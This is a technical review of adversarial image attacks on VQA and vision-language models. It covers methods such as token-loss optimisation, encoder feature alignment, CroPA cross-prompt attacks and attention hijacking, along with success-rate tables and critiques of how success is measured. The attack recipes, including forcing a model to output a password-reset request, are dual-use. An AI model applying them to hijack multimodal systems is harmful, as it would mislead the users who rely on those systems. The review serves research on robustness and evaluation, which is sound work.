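Stronger evidence comes from deliberately changing the attention. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary attacks on text-generating models moved attention from the question to the image in some parts of the network and barely changed it in others. When they added a term to the attack's objective that forced this shift throughout the network, the altered images worked with many more questions.

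Attackers with enough access can also use attention maps to find the pixels that matter most to the answer. Attend and Attack generates its noise from the model's attention-weighted features, and *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses attention maps from open models to choose which regions to change.

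### Does a modular network resist better?

N2NMN builds a different network for each question, and an attacker who changes only the image can't alter the network's layout. In their preprint, Xu and colleagues conclude that N2NMN is slightly more resilient than MCB, but their success rates don't consistently support this. The table gives the results of their own attack on VQA-A, separately for popular and rare targets.

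| Targets | Model | Success rate, lowest to highest image | Targets that worked on all five images | Targets that worked on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | MCB | 98.10–98.20% | 97.90% | 1.60% |
| Popular | N2NMN | 98.43–98.50% | 98.33% | 1.40% |
| Rare | MCB | 91.17–92.10% | 88.90% | 6.00% |
| Rare | N2NMN | 90.00–93.80% | 86.20% | 3.87% |

Measured by attack success rate, N2NMN was if anything slightly easier to fool. With popular targets, the attack succeeded slightly more often against N2NMN on all five images. With rare targets, it succeeded less often against N2NMN on two images and more often on three, and its average success rate was marginally higher, at 92.0% compared with 91.7%.

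The main evidence for N2NMN's resilience is its lower adversarial probabilities, especially with rare targets. In one example consistent with this, the question was "What are the people there for?" and the target was "festival". The attack succeeded against MCB on all five images, but N2NMN gave the target answer on only one and answered "parade" on the other four.

A lower probability doesn't necessarily mean a model is harder to fool, because the probability also depends on how confident the model tends to be. In the three-answer traffic light example, "red" had a probability of 0.858 on the altered image. Suppose a second model always produced logits half as large. It would give the same answer to every image, altered or not, but the probability of "red" would be 0.649.

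As long as the distance penalty was inactive, the attack would even follow the same path on both models until it succeeded, because halving the logits halves the gradient of the gap between them and Adam's steps don't depend on the gradient's scale. The second model would be exactly as easy to fool, but it would look more resilient on a plot of adversarial probabilities. Comparing the smallest successful perturbations would avoid this problem.

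Training data also complicates the comparison between MCB and N2NMN. MCB was trained on both the VQA dataset and Visual Genome, while N2NMN was trained on the VQA dataset alone, so any difference between them could come from the extra questions and answers instead of the architecture. Isolating the effect of structure would require training both designs on the same data, preferably several times each, since two networks of the same design can also differ by chance.

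Both models also use image features from the same pre-trained ResNet-152 network, which may matter more than their differences. In One Image Many Outputs, a variant of their attack that works through such features alone, Chaturvedi and Garain altered a fixed photograph of a tray of food until its features resembled those of another photograph. The altered picture still looked like the tray, but N2NMN answered the question as it did for the other photograph in 72.8% of cases.

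That figure excludes pairs for which N2NMN already gave the same answer to both photographs. The reported noise corresponds to an RMSE of about 10.6 brightness levels, well within the bound of 20. The attack didn't use the question, the module layout or the attention map. If two images produce the same features, everything after the feature network receives the same input, so no arrangement of modules can tell the images apart.

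### Popular targets, rare targets and the choice of image

Attacks failed about five times as often on rare targets as on popular ones, roughly 8% of the time compared with less than 2%. Xu and colleagues defined a popular target as one of the 1,000 most frequent questions paired with one of its three most frequent answers. A rare target paired one of the 1,000 least frequent questions with one of its three least frequent answers.

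The popular targets that failed were among the least frequent in their group, which is further evidence that frequency matters. But the design varies the frequency of the question and of the answer together, so we can't tell which is responsible. A common question with a rare answer might be as hard to attack as a rare question with a rare answer, or much easier.

The choice of source image mattered much less. Across the five images, the success rate varied by about one percentage point for rare targets on MCB and by nearly four on N2NMN. The columns for all five images and none show that the same targets tended to fail on every image. On MCB, the attack failed for about 8.3% of rare targets on each image. If these failures were independent from image to image, about four targets in a million would fail on all five, so we would expect none among the 3,000 targets. In fact, 180 failed on every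 image. Independence would also predict success on all five images for only 65% of the targets, but the actual share was 89%.

VQA-B tests the same idea on a much larger set of 5,000 photographs. For each model, the attack succeeded every time with nine of the ten targets. These nine include odd combinations, such as the question "What does the blue signs represent?" with the answer "handicap", which worked on thousands of photographs chosen without regard to the question.

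The attack failed on a different target for each model. Asked why a girl is standing in the middle of a room holding something in both hands, MCB never gave the target answer, "playing wii", and for most of the altered images it answered "yes". N2NMN resisted the target "japan" for the question "Who manufactured this plane?" and usually answered "china" instead. The preprint records one success for that target among the 5,000 photographs, and the published paper differs slightly.

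The attack failed differently on the two models. N2NMN's "China" is a sensible kind of answer, so the model ranked one country above another. MCB's "yes" doesn't fit a question that begins with "why", but it is the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions on photographs in the VQA dataset. Both models also answered "yes" on most of the altered images for "Why is the man wearing a head covering?", where the target was "navy". The attack apparently lowered the scores of the sensible answers without raising the target's enough, so the model gave an answer that is common overall.

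Chaturvedi and Garain's feature attack helps explain why the source image matters so little. If small changes to an image of a tray of food can give it features close to those of an unrelated photograph, the attacker can reach many of the same features from almost any starting image. Whether any of those features lead to the target answer then depends mostly on the question and the model.

### Answers that don't fit the question

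Xu and colleagues next tried target answers that didn't fit the questions. They took 100 questions from five groups, beginning with "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" or "Where", and gave each an answer suited to a different group, so a question about colour might get a number. With five source images, this made 500 attempts per model.

| Attack | MCB | N2NMN |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7.8% | 4.6% |
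| Carlini–Wagner | 6.8% | 3.8% |

The fall from above 90% to below 8% is far too large to be due to chance in the sample. The difference between the models, 39 successes against 23, is less certain. A target tends to work on all five images or none, so the 16 extra successes could come from only three or four of the 100 questions.

In one example, the question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target answer was "partly". After the attack, the model's most probable answer had a probability of only 4.2%, so the total probability must have been spread over at least 24 answers.

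Such a flat result can arise because the attack's objective always pushes down whichever answer scores highest. If "partly" hardly rises, many answers end up with nearly equal scores.

Even with the top answer at only 4.2%, the target could still be far behind. If the probability of "partly" had ended at 0.01%, an invented figure, its logit would be about 6 below the top answer's. Pushing down the leading answers also brings slower progress over time, because the attack has to lower more and more of them. To succeed, it needs a change to the image that raises the logit of "partly" itself.

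### The answer-frequency test

Xu and colleagues proposed that the language prior explains why some target answers are hard to force. If a model rarely gives an answer to a question, whatever the image, an attacker should find it hard to make the model give that answer. They tested this with a single question, "What sport is this?"

1. They asked each model the question about 5,000 photographs from the VQA validation set and counted how often each answer came up. This count is the answer frequency.
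2. They then used one source image and made each answer in turn the target of an attack, recording the adversarial probability.
3. They sorted the answers by adversarial probability and compared the order with the answer frequencies.

The attack could force every answer that had come up at least once, each with a probability above about 0.1. More frequent answers tended to reach higher probabilities, though the relationship was loose. N2NMN gave fewer distinct answers than MCB, and many of MCB's additional answers were unrelated to sport. Xu and colleagues conclude that N2NMN has a stronger language prior and therefore fewer answers that an attacker can force.

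The test supports only half of that conclusion. The published plots leave out every answer with a frequency of zero, so they show that answers the model sometimes gives are easy to force, but not that answers it never gives are hard to force. The experiment with meaningless targets is better evidence for the second claim, although it didn't measure answer frequencies. A count of zero is also weak evidence that the model never gives an answer, because an answer it gives for one photograph in 10,000 would probably not appear among 5,000.

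MCB's extra training data could also account for its wider range of answers. The test covers only one question and one source image, although using a single image is less worrying because the image had little effect elsewhere.

An independent experiment supports the half that the plots do show. Chaturvedi and Garain reimplemented Xu and colleagues' attack with its default settings and ran it against N2NMN, starting from the photograph of the tray of food. The attack succeeded in every case. The targets were apparently answers that N2NMN had given to the same questions about other photographs, so the model was able to give each target as an answer to its question. The average noise corresponds to an RMSE of only about 5 brightness levels.

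The photographs also influence answer frequency, so it isn't a pure measure of the language prior. A model might answer "tennis" often because many of the pictures show tennis. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) measures the prior more directly, by how accurately a separate network can predict answers from the question alone. Another measure is how often a model keeps its answer when the photograph is replaced with an irrelevant one. N2NMN kept its answer in 1,713 of Chaturvedi and Garain's 5,208 image-question pairs when the replacement was the tray of food, and almost exactly as often when it was an entirely black image.

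### Why the prior limits an attacker

Researchers usually treat the language prior as a defect because it lets a model score well while making little use of the image. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) note in *Counterfactual VQA* that answering "tennis" to every question about sport gives an accuracy of about 40% on the first version of the VQA dataset, and that "yes" is right about 90% of the time for questions beginning "Do you see a".

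They describe the prior as a direct effect of the question on the answer. In their causal diagram, the question and the image each affect the answer directly, and also jointly through what the model learns from combining them. An attacker who changes only the image can influence every route that involves the image, but not the direct route from the question.

A simplified model shows what follows from this. Suppose the logit of each answer *i* is the sum of two parts,

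*z*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ depends only on the question and *g*ᵢ also depends on the image. For the target *t* to beat a rival answer *r*, the attacker needs

*g*ₜ − *g*ᵣ > *q*ᵣ − *q*ₜ

The right-hand side is the advantage that the question gives the rival, and the attacker can't change it. The attacker can only increase the left-hand side, and the bound limits by how much.

Suppose that for "What animal is next to the man?", the question alone gives "dog" a score of 6, "horse" 5 and "partly" −8, and that a perturbation within the bound can give any target an advantage of at most 8 over any other answer. The attacker can easily make "horse" beat "dog", which takes an advantage of more than 1, but can't make "partly" beat "dog", which takes more than 14.

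The all-or-none pattern follows if the largest possible advantage is about the same for every source image. Most targets have a handicap well below this limit and work on every image, while a few have one far above it and never work. Success depends on the image only for targets near the limit. More of the rare targets should be near it, and on MCB about 5% of them did work on some images but not others, compared with 0.5% of the popular ones.

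Real VQA models don't simply add the two parts. MCB multiplies numbers from the question with numbers from the image, so the question also changes how each image feature affects each answer. This can make a meaningless target even harder to reach. In training, every question about animals slightly lowers the logit of "partly", whatever the photograph shows, because "partly" is never the right answer. Training never reinforces an image feature for raising "partly" in response to such a question, so the attacker may find little in the network that would raise it.

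The model thus learns from the same data both to favour common answers and to avoid meaningless ones. Niu and colleagues distinguish "bad" bias, such as assuming that bananas are yellow, from "good" context, such as using the words "what color" to narrow the possible answers to colours. The good context probably accounts for most of the resistance to meaningless targets. The bad bias can help or hinder an attacker, depending on the target. It helps, for example, when the attacker wants the model to call a green banana yellow.

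This makes the prior a poor defence in practice. An attacker rarely needs the model to answer "partly" to a question about animals, and a person reading that answer would notice that something was wrong. Wrong answers that are useful to an attacker, such as "red" for a green traffic light, fit the question, so the prior usually makes them only slightly harder to produce.

Removing the bias could also remove some of the protection. Niu and colleagues' method estimates the effect of the question alone and subtracts it before choosing an answer. On VQA-CP v2, a dataset whose answers are distributed differently in training and testing, this raised one model's accuracy from 39.74% to 49.74%. In the additive example, the subtraction would remove the *q* terms and so the entire handicap of "partly". Niu and colleagues combine the scores in a more complicated way and want to keep the good context,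 so the real effect would probably be smaller. Attacking a model with and without the subtraction, using the same meaningless targets, would measure this effect.

### Out of reach at one distance

All of these experiments used the same bound, an RMSE of 20. A failure therefore means only that the attack didn't find a suitable image within that distance. Some of the hard targets might be reachable at 25 or 30, and others might need only a longer search. In the additive example, a larger bound would raise the attacker's maximum advantage above 8 and make more targets reachable.

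The Carlini–Wagner results suggest that distance isn't the only obstacle. That attack has no fixed bound on distance in its objective, yet it succeeded on even fewer of the meaningless targets. But this is weak evidence, because the attack's fixed weight on distance penalized large changes.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting the attack's success rate against the size of the allowed change and extending the plot until the rate reaches 100%. If it never does, something is wrong with the attack, because an attack with no limit on the change should always succeed against an ordinary classifier, if only by turning the image into a genuine example of the target class.

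That check works for "japan" as the maker of a plane, because a photograph of a Japanese plane could replace the source image. It doesn't work for "partly", because no photograph makes that a correct answer to "What animal is next to the man?" An unlimited attack might still find a strange pattern that produces "partly", but a failure wouldn't show that the attack was faulty.

The rare targets from the validation set can be tested without an attack. People gave each of these answers to the same question about a real photograph, so one can show the model that photograph and check its answer. If N2NMN answers "china" even for a photograph where people answered "japan", it has probably never learned to give "japan" as an answer to this question, and it resists the attack because of this ordinary mistake.

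## When the answer is generated text

A vision-language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list, so an attacker can target any sentence. Each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens before it, and the model has to produce the target's token at every step.

### The loss for a sequence of tokens

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a target answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the attacker minimises

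−ln *p*(*y*₁) − ln *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) − … − ln *p*(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", and every probability also depends on the altered image and the question. Each term is the cross-entropy of one token. The attacker supplies the earlier target tokens, even if the model would have written something else there. This technique, called teacher forcing, yields all the probabilities in one pass. Wang and colleagues explain that backpropagating through the model's own token-by-token generation would take far more computation. The shortcut introduces no error, because the sum is exactly the negative logarithm of the target's probability.

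Suppose the target is "a red light", and two altered images give the following invented probabilities. (The example leaves out the token that ends the answer.)

| Token | Image A, probability | Loss | Image B, probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| red | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| light | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Whole answer | 0.406 | 0.90 | 0.315 | 1.16 |

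Image A has the lower loss, but it fails under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. If "green" has a probability of 0.50 after "a", the model writes "green" instead of the target token and continues from a prefix that the loss didn't cover. One improbable target token can therefore prevent an exact match, even if the others are very probable. Image B succeeds because every target token has a probability above one half.

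If the model instead samples each token according to its probability, image A works better, producing the target in about 41% of attempts, compared with 32% for image B. The summed loss therefore suits random sampling, whereas greedy decoding misses the target if another token is more probable than the target token at any step.

Longer targets are harder to produce because every token must be correct. If each token came out right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a three-token target would succeed in 86% of attempts and a 20-token target in 36%.

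### Forcing captions on recurrent models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced Show-and-Fool, an attack on image captioning, in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*. Their target model, Show-and-Tell, uses a convolutional network to turn a photograph into a vector and an LSTM to write the caption. For their main experiments, they applied the Carlini–Wagner hinge, with a margin of 1, at every position in the caption, so the attack concentrates on the tokens that do not yet lead by that margin. In image A, it would work only on "red", not on "a" or "light".

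For each of 1,000 photographs, the target was a caption that the model had written for another photograph. The attack produced exactly that caption in 95.8% of cases, or 95.4% with the summed log-probability loss. Chen and colleagues chose these targets to stay within what the model could say, so the figures don't show that an attacker can force it to produce an arbitrary sentence.

The changes were tiny, with an average L2 norm of 2.2 on pixel values from −1 to 1. If the images were 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for this image network, that norm corresponds to an RMSE of about half a brightness level. Rounding the pixels to whole brightness levels could therefore undo some of the successful attacks.

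Chen and colleagues also tried targeting only certain keywords, in any position. The attacker doesn't know the earlier words of the caption in this case, so the method uses the model's current caption in their place and updates it every five iterations. The resulting caption contained every keyword in 97.1% of cases with one keyword and 96.0% with three. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the model captioned a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

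Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) found a success rate lower than 95.8% when they tested Show-and-Fool in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*. Its hinge version succeeded on 65.9% of 5,000 pairs of images and target captions. They used a fixed weight to balance success against distortion, while Chen and colleagues had searched for a good weight for each image, which may explain much of the gap.

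Results for their own attack show how much partial success an exact-match measure can miss. On one version of Show-and-Tell, the attack forced the complete target caption in only 44% of cases, but 68% of the words the model wrote matched the target word in the same position. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, another captioning model, it forced the complete caption in 99.3% of cases. Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the image enters each model. Show-and-Tell receives the image features only at the start, so the image has less influence on later words, while Show-Attend-and-Tell receives them at every step. Consistent with this explanation, success on Show-and-Tell fell with each position over the first seven words.

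Leaving three words of the target caption open lowered the success rate on Show-Attend-and-Tell from 99.3% to 56.0%, even though more captions would then count as a success. The attacker no longer knows which words will come before the fixed ones, so it has no certain words to use for teacher forcing.

In a small test, targeted attacks got only one of three captioning models to write a passive sentence, and got none of them to write a relative clause. Most training captions were active sentences, so this difficulty resembles the effect of the language prior in VQA.

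### Exact sentences from vision-language models

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, applied the token loss to OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model whose language part has seven billion parameters. A user can give OpenFlamingo a few captioned example images before the image in question, called the query image. An attacker may be able to alter only the query image, or the examples as well.

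They minimised the loss with 500 iterations of a form of projected gradient descent that sets the step size automatically. The two targets were a four-word request to reset a password and an eight-word sentence.

| Target | Examples | Images altered | Success at ε∞ = 1/255 | Success at ε∞ = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | None | Query | 51.66% | 100% |
| Four words | Four | Query | 53.20% | 100% |
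| Four words | Four | All five | 86.00% | 100% |
| Eight words | None | Query | 4.0% | 83.8% |
| Eight words | Four | Query | 4.3% | 89.3% |
| Eight words | Four | All five | 23.2% | 100% |

The 86% therefore requires control over all five images. With only the query image altered, the examples made almost no difference.

The figures at 1/255 are low partly because the search was short. In a separate test on 100 images at that limit, the success rate was 12% after 100 iterations, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. An untargeted attack, which only has to damage the caption, was much quicker and more than halved the usual caption score within ten iterations.

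Schlarmann and Hein counted an attack as successful if the output contained the target sentence, so the model could add other text. Wang and colleagues tested newer models more strictly, requiring every character to match. They used five harmless targets, from "None." to a 17-word sentence, and a much looser perturbation limit of 16/255. The questions came from VLGuard and version 2.0 of the VQA dataset. The table gives the average success rates of two attacks that minimise the token loss, one using signed gradient steps and the other Adam.

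| Model | Signed steps, VLGuard | Adam, VLGuard | Signed steps, VQA | Adam, VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 98.8% | 66.0% | 92.0% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 85.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 94.0% |

A low success rate with one optimiser is weak evidence that a model resists the attack. On VLGuard, Adam forced Qwen2.5-VL to produce the exact target text in 85.6% of cases, while signed steps rarely succeeded. Adam had no such advantage on the VQA questions, for reasons that are unclear.

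### Matching an image instead of a sentence

Minimising the token loss means backpropagating through the whole language model. A cheaper approach leaves the language model out. The attacker picks a target image *x*ₜ and alters the source image until the image encoder *E* gives nearly the same output for both:

minimise *D*(*E*(*x*′), *E*(*x*ₜ))  subject to  max |*x*′ − *x*| ≤ ε∞

Here *D* is the distance between two encoder outputs, such as their average squared difference. The objective contains no question and no target text. As in Chaturvedi and Garain's feature attack on N2NMN, the aim is to make the model answer any question as it does for the target image.

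The attacker gives up control over the wording. A photograph of a red traffic light may lead the model to write "a red light" or "the signal is red". Some sentences are very hard to produce this way. For example, it is hard to think of a photograph that would prompt "Could you please repeat your question once more?", which was one of Wang and colleagues' targets.

Earlier experiments showed that fooling the image network isn't enough to control the generated text. Chen and colleagues altered photographs so that Show-and-Tell's image network, used as a classifier, always gave a chosen label. But only 22.4% of the captions from one attack and 34.5% from another mentioned that label or a broader category containing it.

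Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted attacks on image encoders alone. On a set of science questions, the attacks cut the encoders' accuracy to below 1%, but three vision-language models lost less than 7% of theirs. Cui and colleagues suggest that these losses were small because many questions were about something other than the attacked content, or came with helpful text. Both experiments steered the encoder by a label or a short description, which is a much looser requirement than matching its full output.

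#### Alignment through the encoder alone

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this approach on four open models. They paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target photographs and altered each one over 50 iterations to reduce the average squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the pair. They tested three limits on the change to each pixel: 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 of the pixel range, or about 13, 26 and 51 brightness levels. Each model then described the altered image in one sentence, and a separate language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether that description meant roughly the same as the target image's.

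| Limit | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | FastVLM-7B | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 levels | 9.2% | 41.2% | 26.4% | 2.0% |
| 26 levels | 20.9% | 47.1% | 27.7% | 1.6% |
| 51 levels | 25.0% | 45.9% | 29.5% | 1.6% |

Since the pairs were random, an attack with no effect would succeed only when the judge wrongly matched two unrelated descriptions. Phi's rates of about 2% suggest that such false matches were rare, so the attack probably caused Granite's much higher rates. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, so making a description wrong was far easier than making it match a chosen scene.

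Attacking through the encoder takes much less computation, because the encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of the models' parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while one through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

#### Replacing one object with another at 4/255

In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) asked whether much smaller changes, of at most 4/255, could replace what a model sees. Their main target was Qwen3-VL, whose language model receives the image as four sequences of visual tokens, with each token corresponding to a fixed region of the image. The attack uses 500 steps of Adam to make every token as similar as possible to the token for the same region of the target image.

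They tested it on 469 pairs of photographs, such as a dog as the source and a cat as the target, and asked the model separate questions about each altered image. An altered image counted as a strict success only if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the source object was there. A fourth question asked for a one-sentence description, which had to be valid language, but its content did not count. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers.

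| ε∞ | Qwen3-VL, strict success | Qwen3-VL, target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, strict success | Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL was thus easier to attack here at 4/255 than in Zini and colleagues' test at 51 brightness levels, even though the success test was stricter. The two studies used different sizes of the model and different image pairs, but the tenfold difference in the number of steps may matter most. Zini and colleagues' low rates in the table therefore probably understate what alignment can do. Alignment can also exceed 38.2% at 4/255. When Zhang and colleagues aligned only three of Qwen3-VL's four token sequences, strict success rose to 50.1%. However, the attack didn't converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps, so it may not work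 equally well on every design.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a token-loss attack on the same pairs, with the target's name as the target text and "What is the main object in this image?" as the question. It beat alignment on that question, but its strict success stayed at about 24% across perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. It often failed to make the model deny the source object. They point out that the token loss has no term for removing the source, whereas alignment overwrites it.

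This explanation is plausible, but the setup also put the token loss at a disadvantage. The attack stopped as soon as the target's tokens had the highest logits, because longer runs had damaged the model's language. An attack that reaches that point within 4/255 will usually stop there even if the limit is 16/255, which could explain the plateau. The attack also trained on one question, while the test used several.

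Many failed attacks produced a mixture of source and target. At 4/255, for 42.4% of the pairs, alignment made the model confirm the target but fail another part of the strict test. Even fully successful attacks could leave parts of the source in the model's answer. In one, the model described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the source photograph of a dog.

On short videos, alignment reached 35.9% strict success at a limit of 1/255, where it almost never succeeded on still images. The videos came from a different dataset, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

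### Does "success" still mean the same thing?

An alignment attack has no target sentence to compare with the output, so it needs a looser measure than exact match. In *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), the model under attack describes the altered image and the target image in at most 20 words. A judge model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with instructions to ignore phrasing and minor details.

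A judge that compares meaning instead of exact wording would accept "left" when the target is "to left". If the attacker wants "a red traffic light beside a road", an exact match would reject "The signal is red", even though that answer gives the attacker everything they wanted. But a judge that ignores details might give a high score to "a green traffic light beside a road", which gets wrong the colour the attacker cared about.

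The similarity score required for success also matters. On the scale in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that two descriptions share a general theme but differ in content. If a study counted every score above 0.3 as a success, a description of one street could count as a match for a description of another.

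As with the older VQA models, some source images may pass the test before any attack, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest roughly how many. They also tried a weaker alignment attack, which never achieved strict success on still images. At 1/255 it barely changed the model's other answers, but the model still confirmed the target in 8.1% of cases, possibly because some of the source photographs already contained the target object.

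Switching from fixed rules to a judge can raise the reported success rate even when the attacks stay the same. *COPEX* (2026) found this for text-based agents, where the rate rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. A single yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show what went wrong. *VisInject* (2026) therefore scores how much the attack disrupted the answer separately from how much of the target appeared in it. The second score distinguishes between verbatim text, close variants (such as "account number" for "card number"), and loose matches of theme.

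Zhang and colleagues use separate questions for a similar purpose, and their results show how much the definition of success can matter. On the same Qwen3-VL images at 4/255, the success rate is 80.6% if the model only has to confirm the target, but 38.2% if it also has to name the target and deny the source. Both figures depend on one judge model, which Zhang and colleagues did not check against human ratings.

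## One question, every question, or only one

Xu and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example in terms of a single question. If the altered image makes the model answer "red" when asked the colour of a traffic light, the attack has succeeded, whatever the model would answer to other questions. This definition suits an attacker who knows exactly what the user will ask. But people often ask several questions about one photograph, or word the same question differently, and the attacker may care about those answers too.

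Suppose a photograph shows a green traffic light and three people on the pavement. The table gives invented answers to three questions about the photograph, first without an attack and then after a perfect attack with each of four aims.

| Aim | What colour is the light? | Should the cars stop? | How many people are on the pavement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | green | no | three |
| One chosen answer to one question | red | anything | anything |
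| The same answer to every question | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Answers that fit a different scene | red | yes | none |
| One fact changed, the rest kept | red | yes | three |

If an attack targets only the first question, the model may answer that the light is red and then that the cars don't need to stop. A user who asks both questions would notice the contradiction. If the model answers "unknown" to every question, the problem is even more obvious, though the user may blame the model rather than the photograph. Answers that all fit a different scene are consistent, so only someone who can see the street would find the error. If the attack changes only the answers that depend on the light, even a user who checks the number of people finds nothing wrong.

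The last three aims all require the altered image to work with questions the attacker has not seen. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) distinguishes this transfer across prompts from transfer across models. (A prompt is any text the user enters with the image, whether a question or an instruction.)

### The same answer to every question

The obvious approach is to add up the token loss over a set of *k* questions:

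minimise −ln *p*(*t* | *x* + δ, *Q*₁) − … − ln *p*(*t* | *x* + δ, *Q*ₖ)  subject to  max |δᵢ| ≤ ε∞

The hope is that an image that produces the target answer *t* for all *k* questions will also produce it for others. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1000 Lies*, found that this works only up to a point, because adding more questions soon stopped helping. Their method, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), also learns a change *u* to the question, which works against the image:

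min over δ, max over *u*:  −ln *p*(*t* | *x* + δ, *Q* + *u*)

A language model represents each word as a vector, its embedding, so *u* can shift a question slightly without replacing any of its words. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Pick one question at random from the set.
2. Change the image by a small signed gradient step that makes the target answer more probable, and clip it to the permitted range.
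3. After every *N* image steps, shift the question's embedding in the direction that makes the target answer less probable.

The attacker discards the shifts at the end, and the user types an ordinary question. As printed, the algorithm computes the image's gradient with the unshifted question, so *u* would never affect the image. This is almost certainly a mistake, since CroPA's results differ clearly from those of the plain sum.

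Luo and colleagues attacked three vision-language models, OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, with ε∞ = 16/255. They chose "unknown" as the target because it isn't a common answer, and counted only exact matches as successes. The test prompts included questions that suit any photograph, questions from the VQA 2.0 dataset about the particular photograph, and instructions to classify or caption it. The table gives the success rates on OpenFlamingo.

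| Attack | General questions | Specific questions | Classification | Captioning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one prompt | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% | 22% |
| CroPA, one prompt | 52% | 69% | 38% | 17% | 44% |
| Plain, ten prompts | 67% | 86% | 64% | 31% | 62% |
| CroPA, ten prompts | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% | 74% |

With 100 prompts, the plain attack averaged 60%, no better than with ten, while CroPA reached 77%. CroPA needed only five prompts to reach 70%. The gap was wider on BLIP-2, where CroPA reached 92% with 100 prompts and the plain attack reached 69%.

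CroPA's advantage over the plain attack depends on how large a change to the image is permitted. At 8/255, CroPA averaged 45% on OpenFlamingo and the plain attack averaged 39%, though the plain attack did better on classification. The perturbation is also made for one photograph, and it almost never worked when Luo and colleagues changed both the photograph and the prompt.

Shifting the question should help because an image that relies on particular wording stops working when the embedding moves, so the optimiser has to find one that relies on it less. Luo and colleagues found that the words closest to the shifted embeddings were always the original ones. The shifts therefore reach points between words that no typed question occupies, which may be why adding typed questions can't replace them. In a test of different step sizes for *u*, the one with the best success rate did not end with the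 lowest loss. This supports the explanation by suggesting that training against harder prompts later improved results on ordinary ones.

#### Common and uncommon target texts

Success varied considerably with the target text, but not according to how common the text is. CroPA forced "metaphor", an odd reply to any question about a photograph, in 87% of attempts on OpenFlamingo, compared with 71% for "very good" and 55% for "not sure". Length did not explain the differences either, since "I need a new phone" reached 79% and "I cannot answer" only 45%. These comparisons cover a dozen texts, without counts of how often each occurs in training data. Exact matching may also penalise some texts more than others. An output of "not sure what it is" would count as a failure for the target "not sure", and few sentences continue as naturally from "metaphor".

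The older VQA models, MCB and N2NMN, almost never gave answers that didn't fit the question, whereas OpenFlamingo answered "metaphor" to 96% of the general questions. OpenFlamingo's language prior may have protected it so little because a language model has learned to write that word in many contexts. However, the studies also differ in their bounds and search methods.

In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments and confirmed the main claims, including that the attack's success does not depend on the target's meaning or word frequency. They also found that the attack was slow. Altering 50 images took more than six hours on a 48-gigabyte graphics card, or over seven minutes per image.

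### Keeping the model's attention on the image

In Attention Hijacking, Wang and colleagues pursue the same aim by controlling how the model divides its attention between the image and the question. They found that in ordinary attacks on InternVL-2.5, an altered image worked with a new question when the answer still drew mainly on the image, and failed when the question regained its influence. The published plots show only one layer of one model, so they illustrate this pattern but don't firmly establish it.

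Their attack tests the idea directly. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which weight the earlier tokens separately. For one head and one token of the target answer, let *A*ᵢ be the average weight on the image tokens and *A*ₜ the average weight on the question tokens. The attack adds this penalty to the token loss:

λ · max(0, *r* − *A*ᵢ/*A*ₜ)²

The full penalty is the sum over all target tokens and a random 40% of the heads, with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Wang and colleagues set *r* to 1.5, so the penalty disappears once the average image token gets 1.5 times the weight of the average question token.

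This requirement is stronger than it sounds because an image usually has far more tokens than a question. With 576 image tokens and 20 question tokens, for example, the image as a whole would get at least 43 times as much weight as the question.

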